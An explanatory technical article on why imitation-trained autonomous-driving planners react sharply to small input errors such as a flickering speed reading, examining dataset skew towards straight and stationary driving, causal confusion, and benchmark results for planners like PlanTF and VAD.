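# Why driving planners trained by imitation overreact to small input errors, and whether straight-ahead driving data explains it

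## How an imitation planner works and how to measure its sensitivity

An imitation planner is a model, nowadays a neural network, that has learned from recordings of human drivers to output the trajectory a car should follow for the next few seconds. The idea dates from the late 1980s. Its appeal is that nobody has to write rules for every situation on the road. A known weakness is that the planned trajectory can change sharply when an input, such as the car's measured speed, is slightly wrong.

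Suppose a car is stationary in a queue, but the speed its sensors report fluctuates between 0 and 0.2 m/s. Ten times a second, the planner takes a new reading and produces a new plan. These plans should be nearly identical, whether they keep the car still or move it forward slightly behind the car in front. But the planner may output "stay" at one reading and "pull away" at the next, making the car lurch or brake although nothing in the street has changed. A popular explanation is that cars in the training data mostly drive straight ahead. Before testing that explanation, we need to know what the planner computes and how large a reaction would be reasonable.

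### Inputs, output and training

The ego vehicle is the car that the planner drives. Its position, heading, speed, acceleration and steering angle make up the ego state. Many planners take as input both the ego state and a description of the scene prepared by other software. One example is PlanTF, which Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Rethinking Imitation-based Planner for Autonomous Driving*. Its inputs include the recent tracks of surrounding road users, traffic lights, a detailed map, speed limits and the route. The inputs are much the same on a real vehicle. Autoware Foundation's *Autoware Diffusion Planner*, a module for an open-source driving system, takes in odometry (the car's measurement of its own motion), acceleration, tracked objects, traffic signals, the map and the route. By default, it plans at 10 Hz with velocity smoothing switched off.

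End-to-end planners start from raw sensor data instead. Those in *NAVSIM* (2024) can use eight cameras and a merged lidar scan, but they too receive the car's speed and acceleration, plus a command to go left, right or straight. So a wrong speed reading can reach either kind of planner directly.

The planner outputs a list of future positions and headings, covering 3 to 8 seconds depending on the benchmark. A separate controller turns this list into steering and acceleration. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) points out that the controller in the widely used nuPlan simulator uses only the first 2 seconds of the plan. If the plan varied only after those 2 seconds, the ride in that simulator would therefore not change.

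The basic training method is behaviour cloning, which is ordinary supervised learning on pairs of a logged situation and the human's response to it. Write $s_i$ for the inputs in situation $i$, $y_{i,t}$ for the position the human reached $t$ seconds later, and $\pi_\theta(s_i)_t$ for the position the planner outputs. Training adjusts the network's weights $\theta$ to make this sum small:

$$L(\theta)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t}\lVert \pi_\theta(s_i)_t-y_{i,t}\rVert_1$$

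Dauner and colleagues trained a very simple planner, PDM-Open, with a loss of this kind on about 177,000 recorded situations. It is a small network with two hidden layers that takes the centreline of the route and two seconds of the car's own motion, and outputs a waypoint for every half second up to 8 seconds ahead. Larger planners add other terms to the loss, such as one for predicting what other road users will do.

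The formula compares the planner's plan with the human driver's one recorded situation at a time. No term penalises a large difference between the plans for two nearly equal inputs or accounts for what happens after the car carries out the plan. How sharply the plan changes between two recorded situations therefore depends on the examples, the network and any extra measures the designers took.

### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

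An open-loop test compares the planned trajectory with the one the human drove, without executing the plan. These tests usually use nuScenes, a set of real recordings collected for perception tasks such as object detection. Planners tested on it plan 3 seconds ahead. In a closed-loop test, the car follows the plan, and the planner then plans again from the car's new position.

nuPlan offers both. Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues (2024), in *Towards learning-based planning*, describe its 1,282 hours of human driving from Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore. A closed-loop run lasts 15 seconds at 10 Hz, so the planner produces about 150 plans in a row. Other vehicles either replay their recorded motion (the non-reactive mode) or follow a simple car-following rule (the reactive mode). Each run gets a score, which most papers put on a scale from 0 to 100. A collision that is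 the planner's fault, or leaving the road, can take the whole score to zero. Otherwise the score is a weighted average of time to collision (weight 5), progress (5), speed-limit compliance (4) and comfort (2). Comfort makes up only an eighth of that average, so a car that lurches in a queue without hitting anything can still score well.

The human driver's recorded trajectory scores 94 in the non-reactive mode on Val14, a common test set. Canevaro, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *DriveMLP*, list the best earlier imitation planner at 90.4 in that mode and 83.3 in the reactive mode. Their own planner, which trains inside a simulator to stay close to the human's trajectory, scores 90.4 in the non-reactive mode and 86.5 in the reactive mode.

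CARLA is a simulator that renders artificial streets, so camera-based planners can drive in closed loop, but its images differ from real ones. NAVSIM instead uses real sensor data. The planner produces a single 4-second plan, and NAVSIM simulates a car following it while other traffic moves as recorded. Because the planner plans only once, NAVSIM can detect a bad plan but not a build-up of errors. *Imagine Smarter, Drive Faster* (2026) describes a second version, which adds synthetic scenes near where the first plan ends and weights them by how close they are to that point. Every planner in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) generally scores lower on these follow-up scenes. NAVSIM is of limited use for the car in the queue because its makers filtered out easy scenes, many of which had a stationary car.

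Open-loop and closed-loop tests can give very different results. PDM-Open scores 86 out of 100 in nuPlan's open-loop test and 50 in the non-reactive closed-loop one, while a decades-old car-following rule scores 38 in the open-loop test and 76 in the closed-loop one. *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* (2026) reports a similar case within a single design, where leaving out one form of data augmentation hardly changed the open-loop error but made closed-loop driving much worse. A good open-loop score is therefore weak evidence that a planner copes with imperfect inputs.

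### Where small input errors come from

Odometry is the most important source of input error in the traffic queue. The car estimates its speed from wheel and inertial sensors, and the estimate can jitter or have a small offset even when the car is stopped.

Localisation, the estimate of where the car is on the map and which way it points, also has errors. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) simulates them with 1 m of position noise and 2° of heading noise, and also adds motion blur to the images. A 2° heading error shifts a point on the lane 30 m ahead about a metre sideways.

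Object tracking adds errors in the position, size and speed of other road users. These errors are smaller in nuPlan than on a real road because its labels come from software that could use later frames as well as earlier ones. Karnchanachari and colleagues say this leaves "very limited perception noise". They also tested the effect of adding noise to the detected road users while keeping the ego state exact. They based the amount of noise on a comparison between these labels and a live system's detections. One planner's reactive closed-loop score fell slightly, from 67 to 64.

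Delay also causes input errors. If a car accelerates at 1 m/s² and the speed reading is a tenth of a second old, the reading is 0.1 m/s too low. *FlowAD* (2026) simulates delay by feeding the planner a frame up to two steps old, and in a separate test multiplies the ego-pose and camera parameters by random factors between 0.95 and 1.05. Tests with realistic error sizes like these are useful, but they usually report the planner's score rather than how far its plan moved.

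Simulators mostly leave such errors out. *A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning* (Hu, Chang and Wang, 2025) lists sensor noise among the reasons a planner that works perfectly in simulation may fail on the road. *Shift & Drift* (Canevaro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) makes the same criticism about sensor delay and imprecise actuators, and introduces a test that adds noise to the acceleration and steering commands. Noisy commands actually take the car somewhere unplanned, and the planner gets a correct report of this, whereas in the queue example the car is where it should be and the speedometer reading is wrong.

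### Sensitivity and the 8-metre yardstick

Sensitivity is how far the planned trajectory moves per unit change in an input. For a plan that ends after $T$ seconds at the point $p_T$, the sensitivity to an input $x$ is the size of the derivative:

$$S_x=\left\lVert\frac{\partial p_T}{\partial x}\right\rVert$$

Cheng and colleagues computed this quantity for a left turn, with respect to each part of the car's motion. One can also approximate it by feeding the planner two slightly different readings and dividing the distance between the resulting endpoints by the difference between the readings. The two methods agree where the response is smooth. If the plan jumps at some threshold, the derivative can be small on both sides of the jump, and only the second method will detect it.

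Some sensitivity to speed is appropriate, since a faster car travels farther. A car that holds its speed $v$ for $T$ seconds covers $vT$, so the endpoint moves by $T$ metres for each extra metre per second. Over 8 seconds that is 8 m per m/s, so a speed error of 0.1 m/s should shift the end of the plan by 0.8 m, and the 0.2 m/s flicker in the queue should shift it by 1.6 m. Only a response well beyond this baseline needs explaining. If the flicker moved the endpoint by 16 m (an invented figure), the sensitivity would be 80 m per m/s, ten times the baseline. The baseline shrinks in proportion for shorter plans, to 4 m per m/s in NAVSIM and 3 m per m/s on nuScenes.

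Holding the measured speed seems to be a fair standard for ordinary driving. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, falsified the speed input of VAD, a camera-based planner, on nuScenes. With the speed set to zero, VAD planned to stay almost still, and its average error at the 3-second horizon was 8.48 m, roughly the distance the human had covered. The error was 4.41 m with the speed halved and 4.47 m with the speed raised by half. A rule that holds the measured speed would give about half of 8.48 m in both cases, so on average VAD responded to these large changes much as that rule would.

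In the queue, the standard is less exact and can be too high or too low. The car in front leaves little room to move, so even 1.6 m may be too much. But a car that is really moving at 0.2 m/s has often just started to pull away, and may be tens of metres down the road 8 seconds later. A large response to a real 0.2 m/s can therefore predict the human's driving well. It becomes a problem when the 0.2 m/s is false and nothing else in the input shows the error.

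Published tests rarely measure errors this small. Halving the speed of a car doing 10 m/s is an error of 5 m/s, twenty-five times the flicker in the queue. Multiplying a stationary car's speed by any factor leaves it at zero, so tests of this type cannot reproduce the error in the queue. We also can't infer a planner's response to small noise from its response to gross corruption. *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (Tang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) repeated the speed tests on its own reimplementation of VAD. Halving the speed gave an error of 4.17 m, close to the earlier result, but setting it to 100 m/s gave 21 m, where Li and colleagues had found 306 m. Two versions of one planner can therefore behave alike under moderate corruption and differ almost fifteenfold under an absurd input, and we can't get the slope near zero from either figure.

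Such results can also understate how far a plan moved, because they give only the change in its distance from the human trajectory. A plan that shifts from 1 m left of the human's path to 1 m right of it has moved 2 m with no change in error. *Lost in Fog* (2026) reports that mild camera noise added 0.01 m to a driving model's trajectory error, but the plans may have moved more than that, since the change in average error is only a lower bound on the average movement.

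### Three questions to keep apart

One can measure how steeply the plan responds to an input at one instant by freezing the scene, changing only that input by a realistic amount and comparing the two plans. This test involves no driving, and the yardstick applies directly.

Only a closed-loop test can show whether driving then amplifies the error. A highly sensitive planner might still give a smooth ride if high and low readings alternate so quickly that the controller and the car's mass average them out. Small errors that all push the same way might carry the car off course even with a less sensitive planner, because each plan starts from where the last one left the car.

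Neither measurement shows what the training data contributed. Finding out requires training the same network on a different mix of driving and measuring again. The data's role is disputed. Tang and colleagues argue that a surplus of straight driving makes planners rely more on the ego state, but they say the root cause is network designs that mix the ego state into the scene features too early. Their redesigned planner reacted less to falsified speeds. Because they kept the same training data, this result shows that design matters but not how much the data contributes.

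## What human driving data contains, and what its skew does to a planner

Most recorded driving is uneventful, consisting of following a lane and waiting at lights. *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving* (2021), which introduced a Waymo dataset for predicting traffic, describes the common case as vehicles that "drive straight at a constant velocity". *NAVSIM* adds standing still. These descriptions combine three regularities that can occur separately: the car goes straight, it keeps its present speed, and once stopped it stays stopped.

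| What the car does over the next few seconds | Goes straight | Keeps its speed | Stays stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruises along a straight road | yes | yes | n/a |
| Brakes for a red light | yes | no | n/a |
| Rounds a bend at a steady speed | no | yes | n/a |
| Waits in a queue | yes | yes | yes |
| Pulls away with the queue | yes | no | no |

For a car in a traffic queue, only the last two rows matter, because they favour waiting over pulling away. A surplus of straight driving favours neither, since both are straight. Because cars mostly keep their speed, the measured speed is a very good guide to what the human does next. Stopped cars also mostly stay stopped, so a planner can learn to do the same and fail to start again, which is the inertia problem.

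The data favours staying stopped more strongly when plans are shorter. If a car waits 30 seconds at a light, the human's next 3 seconds contain no movement for the first 27 seconds of the wait, so 90% of the 3-second examples from this wait train the planner to stay stopped throughout. With 8-second plans the figure is 73%, because the plans begin to include the departure earlier in the wait.

### How much of the data is straight, and what counts as straight

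Li and colleagues report that 73.9% of the driving in nuScenes is straight, rising to 87% in the samples they used for evaluation. *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* (Zhai, Feng and colleagues, 2023) reports that nearly 70% of headings are within 0.2 radians, or about 11 degrees, of straight ahead.

Planners tested on nuScenes usually receive a command to turn left, turn right or go straight, which researchers derive from the human driver's recorded trajectory. As Zhai and colleagues describe the common practice, the command is a turn if the car moves more than 2 m to the left or right in the next 3 seconds, and "go straight" otherwise. The rule doesn't depend on speed, so a car that stays stationary counts as going straight. In one nuScenes recording of a car pulling away, the command is "go straight" at 0.00, 0.19 and 0.51 m/s.

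The rule also labels slow cars "straight" even when they are turning. A car with a turning radius of 5.5 m, steering as sharply as it can, must drive nearly 5 m to move 2 m to the side of its original line. If it covers less than that in 3 seconds, as cars in heavy traffic often do, it is labeled "straight" however sharply it is steering. At 10 m/s, however, a bend of about 8 degrees counts as a turn.

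Li and colleagues split some of their results by driving command, but they do not say how they counted the 73.9%. If they also counted it by command, the figure includes every stationary car in nuScenes, and we can't tell from it how many there are. So we can't take 73.9% as the share of the data in which a car is driving along a straight road.

Because the nuScenes rule uses the car's future position, the command also reveals part of the motion the planner is supposed to predict. When a stopped car's command changes to "turn left", the car must be about to move, or it could not get 2 m to the side in time. *Supplementary Material for NAVSIM* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2024) explains that NAVSIM avoids this by taking the command from the planned route. The command is a turn if the point 20 m ahead along the route is more than 2 m to one side. A car waiting at the entrance to a junction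 to turn left therefore has the command "left" for the whole wait, whereas under the nuScenes rule its command is "go straight" until just before it moves.

*DriveSuprim* (Yao, Li and colleagues) is the source of the usual figure for NAVSIM, that only 18% of the human trajectories turn by more than 30 degrees. For a car at normal speed, a 30-degree turn is a much stricter threshold than 2 m of sideways movement, so the 18% is not comparable with the 26.1% of nuScenes that is not straight. The remaining 82% of NAVSIM trajectories include many bends.

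The NAVSIM figures also show that a car can go roughly straight without keeping a constant velocity. The filter for easy scenes removed those in which a car that holds its speed and heading scores above 80 out of 100. Holding speed and heading scores 79 on average before filtering, against 91 for the human driver, and 22 afterward, against 95. If the 18% describes the filtered scenes (Yao and colleagues do not say), then more than four-fifths of the trajectories still turn by less than 30 degrees in a dataset where holding speed and heading scores poorly.

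nuPlan labels standing still as a scenario type of its own. Wang, Taş and colleagues (2025), in *FlowDrive*, estimate that a million sampled training scenarios might include about 350,000 of a simple stationary car, and about one of a car changing lane with another vehicle ahead of it. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Enhanced Differentiable Trajectory Planning for IoT-Enabled Autonomous Driving*, sorted some 20 million nuPlan scenarios into four classes, from simple to rare, and also found that the simple ones dominate. So in nuPlan, a good part of what people call a surplus of straight driving is probably a surplus of not driving at all.

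### How far trivial rules get

Li and colleagues measured how well a planner can do on nuScenes without perceiving the road. Their simplest rule keeps the current speed and direction. They also trained a small network that receives only the ego state (speed, acceleration and yaw angle) and the driving command. The table compares both with the full version of VAD, the camera-based planner whose speed input they falsified. The average error is the mean of the errors at 1, 2 and 3 seconds.

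| Planner | Average error | Error at 3 s | Hits another road user | Crosses the road edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold course and speed | 0.83 m | 1.33 m | 1.08% | 8.62% |
| Ego state and command only | 0.35 m | 0.59 m | 0.37% | 2.93% |
| Full VAD | 0.37 m | 0.60 m | 0.33% | 2.47% |

A network that cannot see the road matches VAD, which uses six cameras, on average error. A planner can therefore score well on this test without seeing the road, but the result does not show that VAD ignores its cameras. Two planners can reach the same average error in different ways, and VAD leaves the road slightly less often than the network without cameras.

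The hold-course rule's error also indicates how steadily human drivers hold their speed. If the whole 1.33 m were due to changes of speed, a steady acceleration of only 0.3 m/s² would explain it. Typical changes over 3 seconds are therefore small, though large enough for acceleration to be a useful input. Adding the command to a similar network by Zhai and colleagues, which also receives the car's recent trajectory, reduced the average error from 0.35 m to 0.29 m. Some of that gain may come from the fact that the command depends on the human's future path.

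These results depend heavily on the mix of driving. *Bench2Drive* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2024) trained Zhai and colleagues' ego-only network on simulated drives spread as evenly as possible over 44 kinds of scenario, such as cut-ins and detours. The network's average error over 2 seconds was 3.64 m, against 0.73 m for UniAD, a camera-based planner trained on the same clips. In closed loop, the ego-only network completed none of the 220 test routes successfully. The comparison with nuScenes isn't clean, because the driver in these recordings was a trained program in a simulator. Still, the balanced mix is the most plausible main reason that an ego-only network, which equalled the best planners on nuScenes, did so badly here.

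### What a planner predicts when it cannot tell two cases apart

A small example shows how a skew can pull a planner's output towards the common case. Suppose that the human goes straight in 74% of recorded situations, and in the other 26% ends up 8 m to one side. Suppose also that nothing in the planner's inputs distinguishes the two. It then has to give one answer, a sideways position $c$, for all of them. Under absolute and squared error respectively, its average loss is

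$$A(c)=0.74\,|c|+0.26\,|c-8|,\qquad Q(c)=0.74\,c^2+0.26\,(c-8)^2$$

With absolute error, every metre that $c$ moves from 0 towards 8 adds 0.74 to the loss and removes only 0.26. The best answer is therefore 0 m, so the planner always goes straight and is 8 m off in every turn. With squared error, the best answer is the mean, $0.26\times 8\approx 2.1$ m, where no human drove. In general, the median of the human responses minimises absolute error, and their mean minimises squared error.

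Some newer planners do neither. FlowDrive learns to turn random noise into trajectories distributed like the human ones. If it learned the distribution in this example perfectly, it would go straight in about 74% of its samples and turn in the rest.

The same thing can happen to a planner's speed. Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger (2023) found in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models* that nearly all the leading camera-based planners in the CARLA simulator slow down by averaging competing futures, such as stopping and driving on.

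This all assumes that the planner cannot tell the cases apart. If it receives a reliable "turn left" command, it can learn the two cases separately and predict 0 m for driving straight and 8 m for turning left, whether the split is 74/26 or 99/1, as long as the data contains enough turns.

Partial evidence lies in between, and here the skew determines how much of it the planner needs. Let $x$ be some cue in the input, such as a slight steering angle. Bayes' rule gives the odds of a turn:

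$$\frac{P(\text{turn}\mid x)}{P(\text{straight}\mid x)}=\frac{P(x\mid \text{turn})}{P(x\mid \text{straight})}\times\frac{26}{74}$$

A planner trained on absolute error should switch to the turn when these odds pass 1, so the cue has to be about 2.8 times as common before turns as before straight driving. With a balanced dataset, any ratio above 1 would be enough. Straight-ahead bias therefore does make a planner reluctant to turn. In the queue, though, the planner is choosing between waiting and pulling away, so the relevant odds come from how often humans did each in similar situations.

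### Why planners usually fit the common case better

Under ordinary supervised learning, a surplus of straight driving in the data should make a planner better at driving straight, yet the popular explanation blames that surplus for bad behaviour in exactly that situation. Training minimises the average error, so if straight driving is 74% of the data, cutting the error by 10 cm on all straight samples lowers the average by 7.4 cm, while the same improvement on all the turns lowers it by 2.6 cm. More examples also average out the quirks of individual drivers, and they usually lie closer together, which leaves less room for the plan to swing between one example and the next.

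Test results mostly fit this. The extended version of *DriveSuprim* (2025) splits the NAVSIM test scenes by direction. An earlier planner, Hydra-MDP++, scores 87.2 on near-straight scenes but, for turns of more than 30 degrees, 77.7 on right turns and 68.7 on left turns. Li and colleagues found the same pattern in a simple camera-based planner they built, which receives no ego state. With a "go straight" command, its error at 3 seconds was 0.78 m and its collision rate was 0.92%. With a turn command, these rose to 1.23 m and 4.84%. Some of the gap must exist because turns are inherently harder, so these figures don't isolate the effect of having fewer examples.

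Li and colleagues report an exception in the same work. When they gave their planner the additional task of reading the map, its error in straight driving rose to 1.42 m, more than the 1.28 m in turns. They suspect that lane information can interfere when the road is straight. The driving recordings had not changed, so a planner's design can make it do worse in the common case.

A planner can still be unsafe in a queue even if its training data contains plenty of examples of queues. Its average error can be low even if its plan changes sharply when the measured speed goes from 0 to 0.2 m/s. A common label can also contain a rare event. A car that waits 30 seconds at a light gives hundreds of examples of waiting at 10 Hz, but it pulls away only once. A planner could fit the category "straight" or "stationary" very well on average and still do badly when the car pulls away.

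One way to look for this is to split results by change of speed instead of direction. *Not All History Helps* (2026) introduces a small nuScenes test subset of speed changes, identified using only the human driver's recorded motion. It has 189 scored frames from 16 scenes.

### Resampling by manoeuvre

If the mix of driving in the training data causes trouble, the obvious remedy is to change it. In an early example, *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (2016), Bojarski and colleagues at NVIDIA trained a network to steer from camera images and included a higher proportion of frames from curved roads to counter a bias towards driving straight.

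*Driving into the Future* (2023) sorts the data more finely than earlier work to train a world model, a network that predicts what the cameras will show next. It divides nuScenes into 1,048 clips, sorts them into bins by both steering angle and speed, and samples 36 clips from each bin. The resulting set has 7,272 clips, so each original clip appears about seven times on average. This repetition gives rare manoeuvres more weight in training but adds no new situations. Each speed bin is 4 m/s wide, so stopped and crawling cars fall into the same bin, and the balancing does not control the proportion of each.

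Wang and colleagues compared two ways of resampling nuPlan for FlowDrive. The first draws each scenario type in inverse proportion to its frequency, which, taken literally, would give a type with a single example as much weight as all 350,000 stationary examples combined. The second groups the human trajectories into 20 clusters by shape and length, and draws more often from the rare clusters. They found the second method effective and use it in their planner.

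Yao and colleagues vary the directions in the data without repeating any examples. They shift and crop the camera images as if the car had been pointing up to 30 degrees to one side, and rotate the human trajectory to match. The trajectories that score well mostly point forwards in the original data, but all directions are about equally common once the rotated copies are added.

Compared with Hydra-MDP++, DriveSuprim scores 2.9 points higher on left turns, 2.0 higher on right turns and 0.9 higher on near-straight scenes. These gains come from the whole method, which combines rotated images with two-stage trajectory selection and changes to the training labels. Leaving out only the rotated images lowers the overall score by 0.7. Rotation does not change speeds, and a stationary car's trajectory is a single point, which stays the same when rotated. The method therefore reduces the bias towards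 driving straight ahead but not the bias towards staying stopped.

Zhang and colleagues create new examples from existing recordings by treating other vehicles as the ego vehicle. They choose vehicles that change lane, turn, come close to a collision or corner hard, and redraw the scene around each one. This selection favours eventful driving, so it would rarely include a car waiting in a queue. Their planner scores 83.6 in the non-reactive mode and 78.3 in the reactive mode on a set of hard nuPlan scenarios. It also includes a language model and an optimiser that refines the trajectory, so these scores do not isolate the effect of the extra examples.

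For the NAVSIM study, Dauner and colleagues trained two kinds of planner on equal numbers of filtered and unfiltered scenes to check how well different test scores agree. Pairs of models like these would also be well suited to measuring whether the data mix changes a planner's response to a small speed error.

Resampling by the human's trajectory may change how a planner behaves, and not always for the better, because it changes the odds in every situation where the inputs leave open what the human will do. For example, if stationary trajectories make up 35% of the data and fill one of 20 clusters, drawing equally from all clusters cuts their share to 5%, a seventh of what it was. If trajectories of cars pulling away fill another cluster and already make up 5%, their share stays the same. At a moment in a queue where humans waited seven times as often as they pulled away, the two would then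 be equally common in the resampled data, and equal odds are the point at which a planner trained on absolute error switches from one plan to the other.

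## Why planners lean on the car's own motion

Resampling changes how often each manoeuvre appears in the training data, but within any one manoeuvre, a car's current motion still largely predicts its next move. A planner that receives this motion as an input can therefore predict the human driver's actions well while using little information about the scene. If that input is wrong, little else in the network corrects the plan.

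### Causal confusion and the copycat habit

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the standard example. Two identical networks learn to drive from the same recordings. One is given images of the windscreen and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The other is given the same images with the dashboard masked. Both fit the recordings well, but the first drives badly on the road because it has learned to brake when the light is on. The light comes on only once the car is braking, so the network has treated an effect of braking as its cause. The telltale sign of this error, called causal confusion, is that the network drives worse when it has more information.

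De Haan and colleagues produced the effect deliberately by adding the previous action to the inputs in simple control tasks and Atari games. In Pong, the networks with the extra input predicted the expert's moves on held-out data better than the others, but scored lower when they played. De Haan and colleagues also cite another group's experiment in the video game GTA V, where a network learned to drive from overhead images, with or without the car's past path. The version with the past path predicted held-out driving better, but when it drove, it went just over half as far as the other version and had about twice as many collisions.

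Speed is a harder case than the dashboard light. One way to test whether something causes a human driver's actions is to change it directly and watch what the driver does. Switching on the light would not make anyone brake, but changing the car's speed would change what the driver does, since a car at 15 m/s has to start braking for a red light much earlier than one at 5 m/s. A planner therefore needs speed to choose the next action, but can misuse it because it also reflects the driver's earlier actions.

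Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, studied the "copycat problem", in which a network learns to repeat the human's previous action. They consider it the most common form of causal confusion and expect it wherever human actions change little from one moment to the next and the network can work out the previous action from its inputs. Driving meets both conditions. During a long wait at a red light, a rule that copies the previous action is wrong only once, when the human switches from the brake to the accelerator. But a car driven by that rule never moves off, because no human is there to make the first change.

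To test for copying, Wen and colleagues trained networks to control six simulated robots from the two latest observations. They then measured how well a separate network could predict each action from the nine before it. On a simulated humanoid, the squared prediction error was 0.69 for the expert's actions and 0.018 for the trained network's. The trained network was more predictable than the expert on all six robots, and the more predictable it was, the worse it tended to perform. Some copies of a running robot never started moving.

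Withholding the previous action from a planner may not help, because other inputs carry the same information. The drone controller in *Aero-VPA* (2026) copied its last velocity command, and when the designers withheld that command, it used the measured velocity as a shortcut instead. In a car, a planner can infer much about the last pedal command from the acceleration reading.

### A regression with two inputs

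A small calculation shows how strong the pull can be. Let $a$ be the right action now and $p$ the previous action, both scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1, with a correlation of 0.99. The scene also reveals the right action, but imperfectly, through a cue $s=a+e$, where the noise $e$ has variance 0.25 and is independent of the rest. The planner predicts $\hat a=w_p\,p+w_s\,s$, and least squares chooses the weights that solve

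$$w_p+0.99\,w_s=0.99,\qquad 0.99\,w_p+1.25\,w_s=1$$

The solution is

$$w_s=\frac{1-0.99^2}{1.25-0.99^2}\approx 0.07,\qquad w_p=0.99\,(1-w_s)\approx 0.92$$

The planner puts a weight of 0.92 on the previous action and 0.07 on the scene, although only the scene contains the reason for the action. The previous action gets more weight because it alone predicts the right action with an error variance of about 0.02, compared with 0.25 for the scene cue. Adding the scene to the previous action lowers the error variance by only about 7%. For a real network, learning to interpret camera images is much harder than learning to use the previous action, and here it would barely reduce the error.

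More data of the same kind does not change this. The two equations contain only averages over the data (the variances and correlations), so ten times as many recordings would only make the estimates of those averages more precise and bring the fitted weights closer to 0.92 and 0.07. If the designers instead included more moments when human drivers change what they are doing, and the correlation fell to 0.9, the weights would be 0.51 on the previous action and 0.43 on the scene. Better perception would also help. If the scene noise were cut to 0.01 with the correlation still at 0.99, the weights would be 0.33 on the previous action and 0.67 on the scene.

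If the light turns green and the right action jumps by 1, the planner's output moves by only 0.07 at first. If instead the reading of the previous action is wrong by 0.1, the output moves by 0.092, so almost all of the error passes through but it isn't amplified. By the 8-metre yardstick for speed, this response is slightly weaker than the baseline. Reliance on the car's own motion can therefore explain why the scene fails to correct a false speed reading, but it cannot by itself explain a plan that moves ten times as far as the yardstick allows. The response would also have to be much steeper near some readings than it is on average.

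### PlanTF with and without the car's motion

Cheng and colleagues ran the most direct test of this kind on nuPlan. They trained versions of one planner with the same map, traffic and route inputs but different information about the car itself. The table gives each version's score out of 100. In the closed-loop tests, other traffic replayed its recorded motion. The hard scenarios are the ones where a strong rule-based planner did worst.

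| What the planner receives about the car | Open-loop | Closed-loop | Closed-loop, hard scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past motion (two versions) | 90.2 and 90.3 | 56.5 and 61.0 | 48.6 and 52.0 |
| Position and heading only | 81.1 | 86.0 | 68.4 |
| Position, heading and speed | 86.4 | 81.3 | 68.2 |
| The same plus acceleration | 87.7 | 81.8 | 68.7 |
| The same plus steering angle | 88.5 | 83.3 | 65.2 |

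The versions that use past motion score highest in the open-loop test and lowest in closed loop, by 20 points or more. Extrapolating past motion works well in an open-loop test because the motion comes from the same human driver whose next few seconds the planner is trying to match, whereas in closed loop it comes from the planner's own driving.

The evidence against giving the planner its current speed is weaker. Adding speed to position and heading lowers the score by 4.7 points on the ordinary scenarios but only 0.3 on the hard ones. The ranking also depends on how the planner was trained. All the versions in the table learned from perturbed examples, in which the designers randomly shift the car's recorded state but keep the human's trajectory as the answer. This teaches the planner to recover from small deviations. Without these perturbations, the version with only position and heading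 scores 71.9, compared with 80.7 for the version that also has speed and acceleration.

So perturbation with redrawn coordinates raised the first version's score by 14 points and the second's by only one. For a version with past motion, the full set of perturbations and corrections lowered the score from 65.8 to 65.1. Cheng and colleagues suspect that causal confusion is the main problem for the planners that benefited so little, because practice at recovering doesn't stop a planner from extrapolating the car's own motion.

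A planner that never receives the car's speed cannot react to a wrong speed reading. But it also produces the same plan whether its car is standing still in a queue or already rolling, unless something in the surroundings reveals the difference. Cheng and colleagues call this version fundamentally ambiguous and point to its low open-loop score. It is not an obvious choice for a real car, because a smooth plan has to start from the car's actual speed.

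They also examined a single left turn with the version that receives all the inputs. When they changed only the steering-angle input, from 0.15 to 0.5 radians, the planned path left the road. That change of about 20 degrees is far beyond sensor noise, but the road ahead had not changed, and the planner had the map. Randomly hiding the motion inputs during training made the plan in this scene less sensitive to them, which supports the view that the planner had been using them as a shortcut.

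### Blank cameras and false speeds

PlanTF receives a finished description of the scene, whereas VAD plans from camera images. Li and colleagues tested VAD on nuScenes by corrupting either the images or the speed input. With all inputs intact, its average error was 0.37 m. Adding snow, fog, glare or rain to the images raised the error to about 0.45 m. Blanking the images entirely raised it to 0.46 m, even though VAD then detected no objects or lanes. With the images intact, halving the speed input raised the error to 3.19 m, and setting it to zero raised it to 6.16 m.

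The cameras did make some difference. With blank images, the share of plans that hit another road user rose from 0.33% to 0.54%, and the share that crossed the road edge rose from 2.47% to 3.71%. This difference is hard to see in the average error because most of the test drives need little steering or braking. As a control, Li and colleagues also tested a version of VAD without the ego state, and blank images raised its average error from 1.25 m to 4.33 m. So the network can learn to plan from camera images, but it relies on them much less when the ego state offers an easier way to fit the data.

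They saw the same thing inside the simple planner they built. Without the ego state, its internal map of the surroundings was most active ahead of the car. When they added the ego state, training converged much faster, and the activity moved to the area right around the car, often behind it. They concluded that this version had learned almost nothing useful from the images.

Newer models that combine vision and language show related behavior. *EgoDyn-Bench* (2026) tests how well such models understand the car's motion, and finds that they use explicit motion data instead of the images when they receive both. Their answers improve, as expected when the data are correct.

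### AdaptiveAD and CausalVAD

Two attempts to reduce this reliance start from VAD, which turns camera images into a bird's-eye view, a grid of features describing the area around the car. Tang and colleagues object that VAD mixes the ego state into this grid from the start. Their redesign, AdaptiveAD, has two branches. One builds the grid without the ego state, detects objects and lanes, and proposes a plan from the scene. The other includes the ego state and proposes a plan based mainly on the car's motion. A final module combines the two proposals.

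The same lead author took another approach with a different team in *CausalVAD* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which traces the problem to misleading correlations in the data and to training that reinforces any correlation that lowers the error. In nuScenes, for example, vehicles in straight lanes nearly always continue straight, so a planner can overlook the sideways movement of a bus cutting in. They group the internal features of a trained VAD into a small set of typical contexts, then train a new network that estimates how much of each feature merely reflects such a context and subtracts that part.

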